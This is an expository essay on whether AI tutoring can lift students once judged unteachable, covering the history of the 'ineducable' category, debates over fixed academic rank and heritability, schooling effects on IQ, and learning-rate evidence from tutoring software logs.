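# Can AI tutoring raise the skill ceiling of students judged unteachable?

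## What the question means and how learning gains are measured

For much of the twentieth century, education authorities in England, the United States and other countries could declare a child unable to learn and refuse the child a place at school for that reason. They have lost that power, but schools, tests and commentators still write off some students as unable to get beyond a low level. Adaptive tutoring software, which adjusts exercises or explanations to each learner, can give these students a lot of individual practice at low cost. Whether that practice can take them much further depends partly on the software and partly on whether ability sets a limit that teaching cannot raise, which people disputed long before the software existed.

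*Students judged unteachable* are learners whom a school or official has written off, or who have been written off because of a test result, as unable to reach a given standard. That judgement can be wrong. A student's *skill ceiling* is the highest level the student can reach and show without help, given good teaching and enough time. Nobody can observe a ceiling directly. A teacher sees only the level a student has reached so far with the teaching the student has received, and the official category of the "ineducable" child was based on mistaking that level for a ceiling.

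### The "ineducable" child

Under the Education Act 1944, an education authority in England or Wales that found a child "incapable of receiving education at school" had to report the child to the local authority responsible for "mental deficiency". In the history *Origins of 1970 (Handicapped Children) Education Act*, the campaigner Rieser traces the practice to eugenic ideas about fixed, inherited intelligence. From November 1960, according to the *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Hornsey*, officials replaced the word "ineducable" with "unsuitable for education in school". Parents gained the right to request a review every year, but their children still went to training centres or hospitals, outside the education system.

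*All Change for Special Education* (Graham, 2021) reports that as late as 1970 there were 24,000 children in the training centres and 8,000 in hospitals. It also describes an experiment by the psychologist Jack Tizard that did much to discredit the category. Tizard moved severely disabled children from a bleak hospital to a small country house called Brooklands, with a nursery-school programme and plenty of outdoor play. Their language improved markedly compared with that of children who were not moved. Graham knew Tizard, having sat on a government committee that he chaired. The experiment shows that the children's level depended on their surroundings, but it does not show how far that level could rise.

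Parliament debated the end of the category in July 1970. Hansard (1970), the official record, reports the Labour spokesman Brian O'Malley as saying that "No children are ineducable". Another member called it "a theory of despair" to discard every child who scored below 50 or 55 on a single IQ test (the average score is 100). The minister expected real advances in the long run, but warned that the children's capacity to learn would not suddenly grow because a different department had charge of them. Michael Cocks, a new member who had worked in a special school, recalled how hard it had been to teach a boy of 15 that 46 shillings was the same as two pounds and six shillings. Cocks then overheard the boy talking about flowers and plants, and said his knowledge would have done credit to an MP.

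The *Education (Handicapped Children) Act 1970* ended the classification of children as unsuitable for education in England and Wales. When it took effect on 1 April 1971, education authorities became responsible for some 35,000 children they had previously classified this way, and over 400 training centres and hospital schools became special schools, a minister told the Lords in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Handicapped Children*.

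Pennsylvania reached a similar point through the courts. State law let a psychologist certify a child as "uneducable and untrainable", and let schools indefinitely postpone the entry of any child who had not reached a mental age of five. Thomas Gilhool estimated in *The Uses of Litigation* that 20,000 to 25,000 children with intellectual disabilities were out of school in the state, while 50,000 were in school. He represented the Pennsylvania Association for Retarded Children (PARC), which sued with a group of families in January 1971. The state offered to settle after four of PARC's expert witnesses testified. That October, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania approved an agreement that gave every person with an intellectual disability aged six to 21 access to free education by September 1972 (*Pennsylvania Ass'n, Retard. Child. v. Commonwealth of Pa*, 1971).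 The court made the agreement final in May 1972 (*Pennsylvania Ass'n, Ret'd Child. v. Commonwealth of Pa*, 1972).

The agreement drew on testimony from the plaintiffs' experts that all people with intellectual disabilities can benefit from education, that most can become self-sufficient, and that the remaining few can learn some self-care. The state settled without contesting this testimony. The claim is also fairly modest, since it does not imply that everyone can reach a given standard.

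Children with Down syndrome are a useful case of students whom schools once excluded and later taught. In Britain, the diagnosis alone kept them out of school until 1971, according to Down Syndrome Education International's *Education for children with Down syndrome*. By 1987, the researchers Buckley and Sacks could report that 16 per cent of 90 teenagers with the condition were "quite good" readers who managed Enid Blyton's adventure stories, as summarised in *Attainments in reading and number of teenagers and adults with Down syndrome*.

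A less selective count comes from Norway, where Næss, Nygaard and Smith (2021), in *Occurrence of Reading Skills in a National Age Cohort of Norwegian Children*, invited the family of every registered six-year-old with Down syndrome and followed the 43 children whose families accepted. By third grade, eight of them (18.6 per cent) could decode print, which meant reading more than one word correctly from a list in 40 seconds. Earlier studies had put the share between 53 and 87.5 per cent, but each had only 12 to 30 participants, of widely mixed ages. The old label was therefore false, but most of these children, nearly all of them in ordinary schools, could not read a simple word list at about age eight.

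It is hard to say how much further better teaching would have taken such children, because researchers seldom tried the obvious method, phonics, which teaches children to match letters to sounds. *Research on Reading Instruction for Individuals With Significant Cognitive Disabilities*, a digest from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, covers a 2006 review of 128 studies from 1975 to 2003, few of which taught phonics.

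The sorting of students continues in milder forms. Many American schools run remedial tiers, the last for pupils who have not responded to ordinary lessons or small-group help. In England, a school can enter a 16-year-old for the lower tier of the GCSE mathematics exam, where the highest available grade is 5 out of 9. The US armed forces are not allowed to enlist people who score below the 10th percentile on their aptitude test, and some commentators cite this rule as evidence that a tenth of the population cannot learn useful work. These labels often bring extra help and seldom lead to outright exclusion, but the people who apply them still make mistakes. In the 1950s, according to Rieser, large numbers of children who had failed the eleven-plus, the test that decided entry to academic schools, went on to gain academic qualifications. Gilhool cites a study of special classes around Philadelphia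 which concluded that at least 26 per cent of the pupils, and perhaps 68 per cent, did not belong there.

### Level, rate and rank

Someone who calls a student's ability fixed may mean the student's *level* (what the student can do), *rate* (how fast the student improves with practice) or *rank* (where the student stands among peers). People often switch between these meanings, and much of the argument about unteachable students depends on their doing so.

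A child's skills can grow while their rank stays the same, as the original IQ formula shows. IQ was a child's mental age, meaning the age at which an average child does equally well on the test, divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. A child with a steady IQ of 50 has a mental age of three at the age of six, and of six at the age of twelve. The child's mental age has doubled, but they have gone from three years behind the average child to six. A low rank also doesn't determine what a person can manage in life. The Office of Health Economics reported in *Mental Handicap* (1973) that around one million people in the United Kingdom had IQs between 50 and 70, and that most of them lived independently without special services.

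Pennsylvania's entry rule did not separate these quantities. By the same arithmetic, a child with an IQ of 50 reaches a mental age of five at age ten, but a child with an IQ under 35 never reaches it, as Gilhool observed, because the calculation assumes that mental growth ends by the mid-teens. Officials had in effect assumed that a slow rate would stay slow and treated it as a limit on level. They then withheld the schooling that might have tested this assumption.

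Students can all learn without changing rank. Suppose that scores in a year group average 100, with a standard deviation (SD, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average) of 20. If the scores follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, a student at the 10th percentile, with a tenth of the group below, scores about 74. If every student gains 30 points over the next year, this student scores 104, which is above the previous year's average but still at the 10th percentile. Even strong evidence that children keep the same order through school therefore does not show that those at the bottom have stopped learning. Rank matters when students compete for a limited number of university places, but whether someone can read a lease depends on the level of skill they have reached.

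A fixed rate would be a more serious obstacle. As a simplification, write a student's level after *t* hours of practice as

*level = starting level + rate × t*

If teaching cannot change how fast a student learns, it can only add hours, and a student who learns at half the usual rate needs twice as many to cover the same material. School ends on a set date, so a slow rate acts as a ceiling in practice even where no true ceiling exists. Tutoring software could help by raising the rate, through teaching better matched to the student, or by providing the extra hours at low cost.

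### Three generations of tutoring software

*Computer-assisted learning* is practice software with exercises, hints and feedback that people wrote in advance. American universities were trying it out in the 1960s, and schools in many countries now use later versions. Some versions adjust the difficulty for each student, but their responses are still pre-written.

An *intelligent tutoring system* estimates what each student knows, revises the estimate after every answer, and uses it to choose problems and hints. Researchers began building such systems in the 1970s, and by the 1990s some American schools were teaching algebra with them.

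A *language-model tutor* uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to converse with the student in ordinary language. It can respond to questions that its designers did not foresee. It can also give away the answer, so designers often add *guardrails*, which are instructions or design features that make the tutor guide the student and withhold solutions.

### Reading a measured gain

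Researchers usually report what a programme achieved as an *effect size*:

*effect size = (average score of taught group − average score of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of scores*

Dividing by the standard deviation (SD) puts different tests on a common scale. If scores are normally distributed, an effect size can also be converted into a change in one student's percentile. A student at the 10th percentile scores 1.28 SD below the average. Adding the effect size to that position and converting back gives the student's new percentile. A small gain moves an average student up more percentiles than a student near the bottom, because more scores lie close to the average. A gain of 2 SD moves the student at the 10th percentile up more than the average student, because it carries the lower-scoring student through the middle of the distribution, where scores are most concentrated.

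| Effect size | Student starting at the 10th percentile | Student starting at the 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 SD | 11th | 52nd |
| 0.3 SD | 16th | 62nd |
| 2 SD | 76th | 98th |

In 1984, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed an effect of 2 SD for one-to-one human tutoring. The percentiles in the table compare the student with people who did not get the programme. If every student in the country gained 0.3 SD, they would all reach a higher level but keep the same rank.

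The effect size also depends on which group's standard deviation is used in the formula. The same six-point gain is 0.3 SD in a whole year group with a standard deviation of 20 points, but 0.6 SD in a remedial class with a standard deviation of 10.

Trials of tutoring programmes often report two effects because many students barely use the programme they are given. The *intent-to-treat effect* is the effect on everyone assigned to the programme, whether or not they used it. The *effect on participants*, also called treatment-on-the-treated, is the estimated effect on those who used it as intended. For example, a trial might offer software to 1,000 students, of whom 400 use it, and find that the whole group ends up 0.12 SD ahead of the comparison group. If the offer did nothing for the other 600, and nobody in the comparison group had the software, the effect on the 400 is 0.12 ÷ 0.4, or 0.3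 SD. The 0.12 is the relevant figure for a head teacher deciding whether to buy the software. The 0.3 is closer to what the software does for a student who works with it, but it may not carry over to those who didn't use it. Comparing the 400 with the 600 directly would be worse than using either figure, since students who choose to practise probably differ from the rest in other ways.

The choice of test can affect measured learning gains as much as the choice of students. Researchers who write their own test tend to ask about exactly what the programme taught, often in the format students practised, while the comparison group may never have met the material. A standardized test samples a whole year's curriculum, so a six-week unit on fractions can affect only a few of its questions. Effects are therefore usually larger on researchers' own tests. Those gains are real, but they show that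 students learned the unit, not whether they became better at mathematics. Standardized tests can also miss progress by students far below grade level. A 13-year-old who advances from the arithmetic of a seven-year-old to that of a nine-year-old may still get almost nothing right on a test written for 13-year-olds.

An average can also hide who gained. If the top third of a class gains 0.6 SD, the middle third 0.3 SD and the bottom third nothing, the average effect is a respectable 0.3 SD, even though the students judged unteachable did not improve. Only a separate figure for the lowest performers would show this.

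Even that figure can be misleading without a comparison group, because some of the lowest scorers were unlucky or unwell that day and will do better next time anyway. If scores from two sittings of a test have a correlation of 0.8, students who score at the 10th percentile the first time will on average score near the 15th the second time, with no teaching in between. That gain is almost as large as the gain from an effect of 0.3 SD.

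### What would show that a ceiling had moved

Evidence that AI tutoring raises the skill ceiling would be a large, lasting gain in unaided performance among the lowest performers. *Unaided performance* is what a student can do on a test with no AI or tutor available. Gains must be measured this way because a student who solves equations with a tutor's hints may be unable to solve them alone. Measured gains also often shrink after a programme ends, which researchers call *fade-out*, so a test on the final day of term is weak evidence about a ceiling.

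A student at the 10th percentile needs to gain about 0.44 SD to reach the 20th percentile and 1.28 SD to reach the average. A more direct criterion is whether students meet the particular standard they were judged unable to meet. Although it makes no practical difference to the students, meeting it would strictly show that the earlier estimate of their ceiling was too low, not that the ceiling had risen, since a ceiling is by definition what a student can achieve with good teaching and enough time.

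A trial that finds no such gain is harder to interpret. The students may have been close to their ceilings. Forty minutes a week with one program for a single term may also have been neither good teaching nor enough time.

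## Long-run studies of rank, heredity and test scores

In *Education Doesn't Work 3.0*, the American writer Freddie deBoer argues that students' academic ranks hardly change during their education, probably because of something inherent in each student. He wrote his doctoral thesis on a test of college learning and later managed student assessment at Brooklyn College. He accepts that children learn at school and thinks schools are worth paying for, but he rejects the assumption, which he finds on all sides of the American debate, that good enough teaching could bring almost any student to any standard.

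He holds three beliefs, with descending confidence:

1. Students settle into a rank early and, with few exceptions, keep it for as long as they study. He considers this beyond debate.
2. Since ranks have stayed put through decades of spending and reform, each student probably has some inherent academic potential. He finds this hard to avoid once one accepts the first belief.
3. Genes are the simplest explanation of that potential. He calls this speculative, and in a shorter essay deBoer thinks interactions between genes and environment likelier than genes alone.

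He also claims that inherent potential "ultimately" bounds the proficiency a student can reach. He has never played tennis, for example, and says that coaching would improve his game but his natural ability would still limit how good he became. This claim is about level, whereas his first belief is about rank, and the evidence for the two is very different.

### How often students change places

There is good evidence that students' academic rank is stable. *The stability of educational achievement across school years* (Rimfeld, Malanchini and colleagues, 2018) followed about 6,000 pairs of twins in England and Wales from age 7 to the GCSE exams at 16, using their results in English and mathematics. The correlation between scores at any two ages was between 0.66 and 0.85, where 0 means no relation and 1 means every child kept the same relative position. deBoer also cites a meta-analysis (a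 statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 363 longitudinal studies and more than 740,000 people. He reports that it found rank in school achievement to be highly stable, but he does not give the correlation.

Intelligence test scores are about as steady. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 205 studies of 87,408 people and estimated a correlation of 0.76 for 20-year-olds who take a second test five years later. It also cites the Scottish Mental Surveys, which tested children at age 11. Their scores correlated at 0.67 with their scores 59 years later, and at 0.54 after 79 years, when they were about 90.

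Even so, with a correlation of 0.7, children's ranks can change a fair amount. If scores are normally distributed, children at the 10th percentile at age 7 will on average be near the 18th percentile at 16. About half of them will be in the bottom fifth, and about one in ten will be above average. Some of this movement is only noise in the tests. deBoer allows for some "wiggle" of this kind, and his claim about students in general still holds, but a school that wrote off every seven-year-old at the 10th percentile would be wrong about many of them.

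Test scores are an even weaker basis for judging younger children. Breit and colleagues found that scores are not very stable before school age but become more stable rapidly during childhood. They take a correlation of 0.80 between two tests as the minimum for decisions about an individual. By their estimates, children's scores reach that standard only after age seven, and then only when the tests are a short time apart. They also mention tentative evidence that in low-scoring groups, a person's pattern of strengths and weaknesses is not very stable from one test to the next.

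### Attempts to change the order

Students' ranks could stay steady because their circumstances do, since a poor child in a weak school usually stays poor and stays in that school. deBoer answers that governments and researchers have repeatedly changed students' circumstances and the ranks have barely moved. His best evidence comes from school lotteries. When a lottery decides who gets into a sought-after school, the winners and losers should be alike in ability and motivation, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the school. He cites lotteries in Chicago, New York and China in which winning made no difference to results. Randomized trials of computers for American students and laptops for children in poorer countries also found no measurable effect on learning.

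He also describes what happened when France ended compulsory military service in the late 1990s. Many young men who would have been in the army enrolled in higher education, but the number who graduated hardly rose. On his account, conscription had been keeping out students who were not equipped to do well in higher education. Project Follow Through, an American experiment with more than 200,000 children, compared almost two dozen models of teaching. He concludes that none of them lastingly changed how students ranked against one another.

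deBoer adds an argument that would hold even if better methods turned up. A method that helps the weakest students will usually help the strongest too, so everyone moves up and the gaps remain. To move weak students up in rank, a programme would have to work reliably, be cheap enough to use everywhere, and somehow reach only the students who are behind.

DeBoer asks what reliably raises the students at the bottom and answers "Nothing," but his evidence is more mixed. He reproduces a chart of 25 education studies in which 18 found no clear effect, one found harm and six found a benefit, though he doubts some of the six. He also reports research in which urban charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) raised test scores, but he suspects these schools of choosing their students. Most of the failed interventions on his list changed a child's school, classmates or equipment, and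 hardly any gave weak students much more individual teaching.

### Twins and DNA

The case for genes rests mainly on twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in their school results than fraternal twins are, genes are the likely reason. A rough calculation doubles the difference between the two correlations. Suppose identical twins' scores correlate at 0.8 and fraternal twins' at 0.5:

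*heritability = 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6*

*shared environment = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2*

*individual environment = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2*

Shared environment means whatever makes children in one family alike apart from their genes. Individual environment is everything else, including measurement error. Rimfeld and colleagues found that genes accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the differences in school achievement at every age from 7 to 16, and shared and individual environment for roughly 20 per cent each. Genetic differences also accounted for about 70 per cent of the part of achievement that stayed stable over those years, and still about 60 per cent after the researchers allowed for differences in intelligence.

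Studies that measure DNA directly give lower figures than twin studies. Common genetic variants accounted for about 30 per cent of the differences in achievement among unrelated children. A polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of variants, predicted about 4 per cent of the differences at age 7 and 10 per cent at 16. The researchers expected larger genetic datasets to improve the prediction. These methods miss some genetic influences that twin comparisons pick up, so the lower figures do not refute the higher ones. But even at 16, the score predicts too little to be of much use for judging one child.

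Some of what such a score predicts comes from the home. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) compared American siblings, whose genetic differences from each other are a matter of chance. On tests of accumulated knowledge, the polygenic score predicted about half as much of a difference between siblings as between children of different families. Parents pass on genes and also create a home that reflects those genes.

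### Test scores and complex work

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson has argued that differences in test scores still matter after school. Her definition of intelligence, which Breit and colleagues use, includes the ability to "learn quickly and learn from experience". If tests measure that ability, people who score higher should get more out of the same training. They should also have an advantage in jobs that keep producing new problems, where workers must go on learning without a teacher. The advantage should be small in routine work and larger in more complex work. This is a stronger challenge to tutoring than a low exam mark, because software might teach a low-scoring student a set of procedures and the student could still struggle in a job where the procedures keep changing.

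Researchers find that people with higher scores perform better at work on average, but it is less clear what this implies for someone whose score has risen through teaching. In their review, *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) knew of no study that had tested whether IQ points gained through education improve people's work or health. The gains might bring the usual benefits of a higher score, or they might be limited to the skills tested. Gottfredson's argument also assumes that low scorers learn more slowly from the same practice, which can be tested directly with records from tutoring software.

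### What heritability leaves open

Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a particular population that comes from genetic differences:

*heritability = variance due to genetic differences ÷ total variance*

Heritability describes the spread of scores and does not depend on their average. deBoer gives a useful example, though he uses it to make another point. Half of a hunter-gatherer tribe, picked at random, moves to a city and takes up a modern diet. The movers get fatter, while genes still partly explain who is fatter than whom. Suppose every mover gains exactly 15 kilograms. Their order by weight and the heritability of their weight stay the same, because adding the same amount to everyone changes neither the genetic variance nor the total variance. Likewise, if better teaching raised every child's reading score by the same amount, the children's ranking and the heritability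 of their scores would not change, even at a heritability of 100 per cent.

Heritability also depends on how much environments differ. Say genetic differences contribute 60 units of variance and environmental differences 40. If a reform halved the environmental part by making schools and homes more alike, heritability would rise from 60 to 75 per cent (60 ÷ 80) without any change in any child's potential.

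An inherited cause also does not rule out an effective treatment. Phenylketonuria, a genetic disorder, causes severe intellectual disability in untreated children, but a special diet started soon after birth largely prevents it. A twin study of only untreated children would have correctly attributed the disability to genes, but it would not have shown that a diet could help.

The twin figures support part of deBoer's case. If all differences in shared environment disappeared, the standard deviation of school results would fall by only about a tenth, from 1 to 0.89 (the square root of 0.8), so making ordinary homes and schools equal would leave most of the ranking as it was. But a 20 per cent share of the variance can still make a substantial difference to an individual child. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2), so a child who moved from average surroundings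 to surroundings 2 SD better would gain about 0.9 SD, enough to take a student from the 10th percentile to about the 35th. The calculation assumes that the twin model is right and that the shared part really is environmental, which some researchers doubt. It also doesn't show which features of those surroundings matter.

### What an extra year of school does to IQ

IQ is the measure people most often treat as fixed, so the effect of schooling on it is a useful test. More intelligent students stay in education longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate the effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled 142 estimates, from data on more than 600,000 people, that dealt with this problem in one of three ways.

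| Design | Comparison | IQ points per extra year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test as a control | Adults with more and less schooling, after adjusting for an IQ test they took when young | 1.2 | The adjustment is incomplete, so some of the apparent gain may have been there already |
| Change in the law | People who had to stay at school longer after a reform, and those who did not | 2.1 | Estimates are imprecise and apply to people who would otherwise have left at the minimum age |
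| School-entry cutoff | Children whose birthdays fall on either side of the date that decides their school year | 5.2 | The studies did not follow the children into adulthood |

The second design is the most informative about students schools expect little of, because these laws mainly affect young people who would otherwise have left as soon as they could. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, in different areas at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of this reform that used the tests over 100,000 men took on entering military service at 19. Each extra year of school added 3.7 points on average. The pooled gain across studies of such reforms was 2.1 points per extra year, or about 0.14 SD, enough to move a student from the 10th percentile to the 13th. In these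 studies the gain did not appear to shrink with age, even among people in their early seventies.

The first design provides the weakest evidence of cause and effect. Among people with the same childhood score, those who went to university were probably a little more able already, since one test measures ability imperfectly. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, reanalysed a British cohort born in 1970, correcting for this and for a rather crude adult test. The estimated effect fell to 0.4 points per year of higher education. They consider the other two designs, which rely on natural experiments, much stronger.

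Mendelian randomization is another kind of natural experiment. It uses inherited genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a substitute for random assignment to it. With this method, *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* estimates that a year of schooling raises intelligence by 0.16 SD, or about 2.4 IQ points, and also finds that intelligence affects how long people stay in school. The method can mislead if the variants affect intelligence other than through schooling.

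Each year of schooling very probably raises IQ scores by a modest amount. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether the gains add up over many years, whether they reflect general ability or narrower skills, or whether weaker students gain more than stronger ones.

### Why stable ranks do not show a ceiling

Judd and colleagues studied 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11, using the school-entry cutoff to separate the effect of schooling from that of age. A year of school raised scores by 0.22 SD on tests of knowledge and by 0.14 SD on tests of reasoning and of working memory (holding information in mind while using it). Two years of school had a larger effect than a difference of 1 SD in either family circumstances or polygenic score. The gain was about the same whatever a child's background or polygenic score, and they concluded that schooling did not change the rank order. However,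 they showed only that the gain did not depend on those two characteristics, so some children may still have overtaken others. They also could not rule out very small differences in the gain, which might build up over a school career.

One would expect this pattern if ordinary schooling raises everyone by a similar amount. A year group can keep its order while every student in it improves, so a static hierarchy does not imply a cap on learning, contrary to deBoer's argument.

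Long-run studies also follow children through whatever teaching their school systems provided. In many systems a low early score leads to a lower set or a simpler curriculum, which helps to keep the student's rank low. Very few of these children can have had years of skilled individual tutoring, so we can't tell from the correlations what it would have done. The correlations would also change little if a few of the children had received it. Even if a programme raised the whole bottom tenth of a year group by 0.5 SD, a large gain, and did nothing for anyone else, a correlation of 0.70 between early and late scores would fall only to about 0.65.

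deBoer could fairly reply that an untried kind of teaching is not evidence of anything, and that people have pinned their hopes on many new methods before. That is a good reason to expect a modest result from the next one. It does not tell us the result, and only trials that give weak students much better or much more teaching can do so.

### Whether rank matters more than level

Even if those trials succeed and weak students reach a higher level, deBoer argues that they will not gain much economically if everyone else improves too. Colleges choose among applicants, employers hire the better candidate, and by definition one student can rise in rank only if another falls. He concedes that some tests, such as the driving test, only require a person to reach a standard, but he thinks they are the exception. When advisers told people that pharmacy was a safe career, so many trained for it that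 the advantage disappeared.

Selective universities have a limited number of places, so a student can gain one only if another loses it. Tutoring software makes this problem worse because, although it might be cheap enough to use everywhere, as deBoer requires, stronger students will then have it too.

The argument is weaker for work in general. A customer may compare several plumbers, as he says, but someone who cannot read the installation instructions will not be among them, and a below-average plumber still gets work when there is enough demand. The number of jobs in a trade is not fixed, unlike the number of places in the top fifth. Evidence on pay does not settle whether level or rank matters more. Another Mendelian randomization study, *Multivariable two-sample Mendelian randomization estimates of the effects of intelligence and education*, puts the direct effect of education on household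 income at 2.0 to 6.6 times that of intelligence. That might be because school teaches useful skills, which would favour level, or because employers use qualifications to sort applicants, which would favour rank. It is also unclear how much either will matter once AI can do much of the work.

deBoer also underrates what a change in level can mean for a student near the bottom. He says that a student at the 20th percentile will certainly not have learned enough in absolute terms. Yet what a student at a given percentile can do changes over time, and he reports the figures himself. Between Americans born in 1957 and those born in 2007, mathematics scores rose by 0.95 SD and reading scores by 0.20 SD. If the spread of scores stayed the same, a student at the 17th percentile of the later group was as good at mathematics as the average student of the earlier one. That student probably got no nearer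 to a selective university, but could do mathematics that half of the earlier generation could not. deBoer acknowledges these gains, and says that if learning were all we cared about, "we could already declare victory."

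## Practice records: do weaker students learn more slowly?

How far weak students can advance before school ends depends partly on whether they learn more slowly than their classmates, and by how much. Teachers and psychologists argued about this for decades with little data. Tutoring software logs every answer a student gives, in order, so researchers can now estimate how much each extra exercise helps.

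### Aptitude as time

In 1963 the American psychologist John Carroll proposed that a student's aptitude for a task is the time the student needs to learn it, given ideal teaching and enough motivation. Educational Psychology Interactive's *Overview of Classroom Processes* (2006) gives his model as a formula:

*school learning = f(time spent ÷ time needed)*

The *f* means only that learning depends on the ratio of time spent to time needed. Time spent depends on how much time the teacher allows and how much of it the student spends working. Time needed goes up when the teaching is poor or the student has trouble following it. A student who needs 20 hours to learn fractions and gets 10 will probably fail the test, and the school may then judge them unteachable.

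Benjamin Bloom, the psychologist who claimed an effect of 2 SD for tutoring, built on this model. Schools give all students roughly the same time and get very different results. Bloom inferred that most students would reach the same standard if schools let the time vary instead. In this approach, called *mastery learning*, students move on only after showing command of the current unit. He also believed that students' learning rates become very similar under good conditions, so slower students would not need extra time forever.

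Robert Slavin and Marshall Arlin objected in the 1980s that extra time for slower students must be taken from other lessons. If a teacher keeps the whole class on fractions until the last student has mastered them, the quick students wait and everyone covers less of the syllabus. If the slow students catch up while the others do something else, they miss it. Arlin also doubted that the differences between students would go away. In two 1984 papers he found substantial variation in how long students took, as Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024) note in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*.

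Software partly resolves this objection, since students who work at their own pace do not hold each other up, but it cannot lengthen the school day. Suppose a course allows 120 hours, and one student needs 100 and another 150. The second student needs 30 hours more than the course allows. If that student simply started behind, they need the extra hours only once, but if they learn at two-thirds of the other's speed, they will have the same shortfall in every course.

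### From exercise logs to a learning rate

To distinguish students who start behind from students who learn slowly, researchers first split a course into small skills, which they call knowledge components. Similar problems may need different skills. A student can solve 2 × 8 − 30 by working from left to right, but 30 − 2 × 8 also requires knowing that multiplication comes first. For each student and skill, the log then gives a sequence of attempts, each marked right or wrong on the first try.

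The usual statistical tool is the *Additive Factors Model*. It works with the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of getting it right. A probability of 50 per cent is a log-odds of 0, 55 per cent is 0.20 and 80 per cent is 1.39. Accuracy cannot go above 100 per cent, so gains in percentage points shrink as a student improves, whereas log-odds can go on rising in a straight line:

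*log-odds of a correct answer = starting point + learning rate × number of earlier attempts*

The *individual* Additive Factors Model calculates a student's starting point on a skill by adding an overall average, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill, because some students know more at the outset and some skills are easier. It calculates the learning rate from the same three parts. As Liu and Koedinger explain in *Variations in learning rate*, the original version had no learning rate for each student, so it could not show whether some students learn faster than others.

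If students gain 0.09 log-odds per attempt and mastery means 80 per cent accuracy (1.39 log-odds), a student who starts at 0.20 (55 per cent correct) has to gain 1.19, which takes about 13 attempts. A student who starts at 1.03 (74 per cent) has to gain 0.36, which takes about four. Both improve by the same amount with each attempt, but a teacher would naturally call the student who needed 13 a slow learner.

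### Similar rates in 27 datasets

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, fitted this model to 27 datasets from tutoring systems, online courses and educational games. The data covered 1.3 million answers by 6,946 learners, from late elementary school to college, in mathematics, science and languages. The researchers had hoped to identify fast learners and find out what they did differently.

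Koedinger and colleagues found that students differed greatly in starting point but little in learning rate. Students in the lower half of a course typically began practice at about 55 per cent correct and those in the upper half at about 75 per cent, although both groups had usually had a lesson or a reading on the material. A student at the 25th percentile of starting point needed about 13 attempts to master a typical skill, and one at the 75th needed about four. For learning rate, the same percentiles needed about eight and seven attempts. The researchers concluded that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn.

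The number of attempts also predicted performance better than the time since a student first met a skill. The version of the model that used calendar time fitted best in only one of the 20 datasets that allowed the comparison. Students therefore seem to have improved through practice, not merely because they were further into the course.

Simpson and colleagues repeated the analysis on six geometry topics in MATHia, an American mathematics tutoring system made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. The data came from over 15,000 students in the 2022–23 school year. Differences in learning rate were again small compared with differences in starting point, though they varied considerably by topic. In the topic where rates differed most, a student at the 75th percentile learned about 1.3 times as fast as one at the 25th. The model's estimates of the average starting point were very uncertain,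 and the researchers advised against accepting its results without further checks.

In *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues (2025) examined whether chemistry students at American community colleges who start out weaker learn more slowly. Students with weak mathematics learned chemistry as fast as the others. Those who knew less chemistry at the outset were slightly slower, needing 17 attempts where the others needed 16.

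Research outside tutoring software has similar but less clear findings. In *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021) pooled 8,776 results on what students knew before and after a period of learning. Scores before and after correlated at 0.53, so students largely kept their order. Prior knowledge hardly predicted how much of the remaining material a student then learned (a correlation of −0.06). But this second correlation varied greatly between studies, and measuring gains this way favours students who start high. A student who goes from 80 to 90 per cent counts as having learned half of what was left, the same as one who goes from 0 to 50.

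Some of the researchers take the similar rates to mean that "every learner can learn anything" with enough practice in a supportive system (*An Integrated Platform for Studying Learning with Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, 2025). That is a very broad conclusion, and the paper concedes that nobody has yet explained why the rates are so similar.

### Learning before the first exercise

Justin Skycak, who taught an accelerated mathematics programme in Pasadena, California, argues in *Critique of Paper* that the model wrongly treats much of the difference between fast and slow learners as a difference in starting point. In the datasets, practice usually follows a lecture or a reading, so the "starting point" already includes what students learned from it. If two students know equally little before a lesson, and one comes out at 75 per cent and the other at 55, the first has learned more from the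 same teaching. The model counts this as a head start, and because it estimates that both then improve by 0.08 or 0.09 per attempt, their learning rates look the same.

Practice logs alone cannot settle whether weaker students learn more slowly, because they include no test from before the lesson. A student's starting point in the logs reflects both what they knew before the lesson and what they learned from it. Part of the gap between 13 attempts and four may therefore come from differences in learning speed.

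Skycak describes a boy he mentored who solved about 400 calculus problems in a year and got a 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement exam. The five students in Skycak's class, who had scored well on a placement test, solved about 4,000 problems each and averaged 3.6 on the exam. Skycak attributes the difference to the boy's ability to generalise from few examples. But the boy had also talked about mathematics with Skycak every weekend for three years, which gave him considerable opportunity to learn.

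Skycak also objects to the word "similar". The slower quarter of students gained about 1.7 percentage points per attempt and the faster quarter about 2.6. The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner* gives the same figures. By this measure the faster students learned 1.5 times as fast, and Skycak puts the ratio at two in log-odds. The ratio depends on which published summary one uses. A typical learning rate of 0.09, with a gap of 0.018 between the 25th and 75th percentiles, implies a ratio of only about 1.2.

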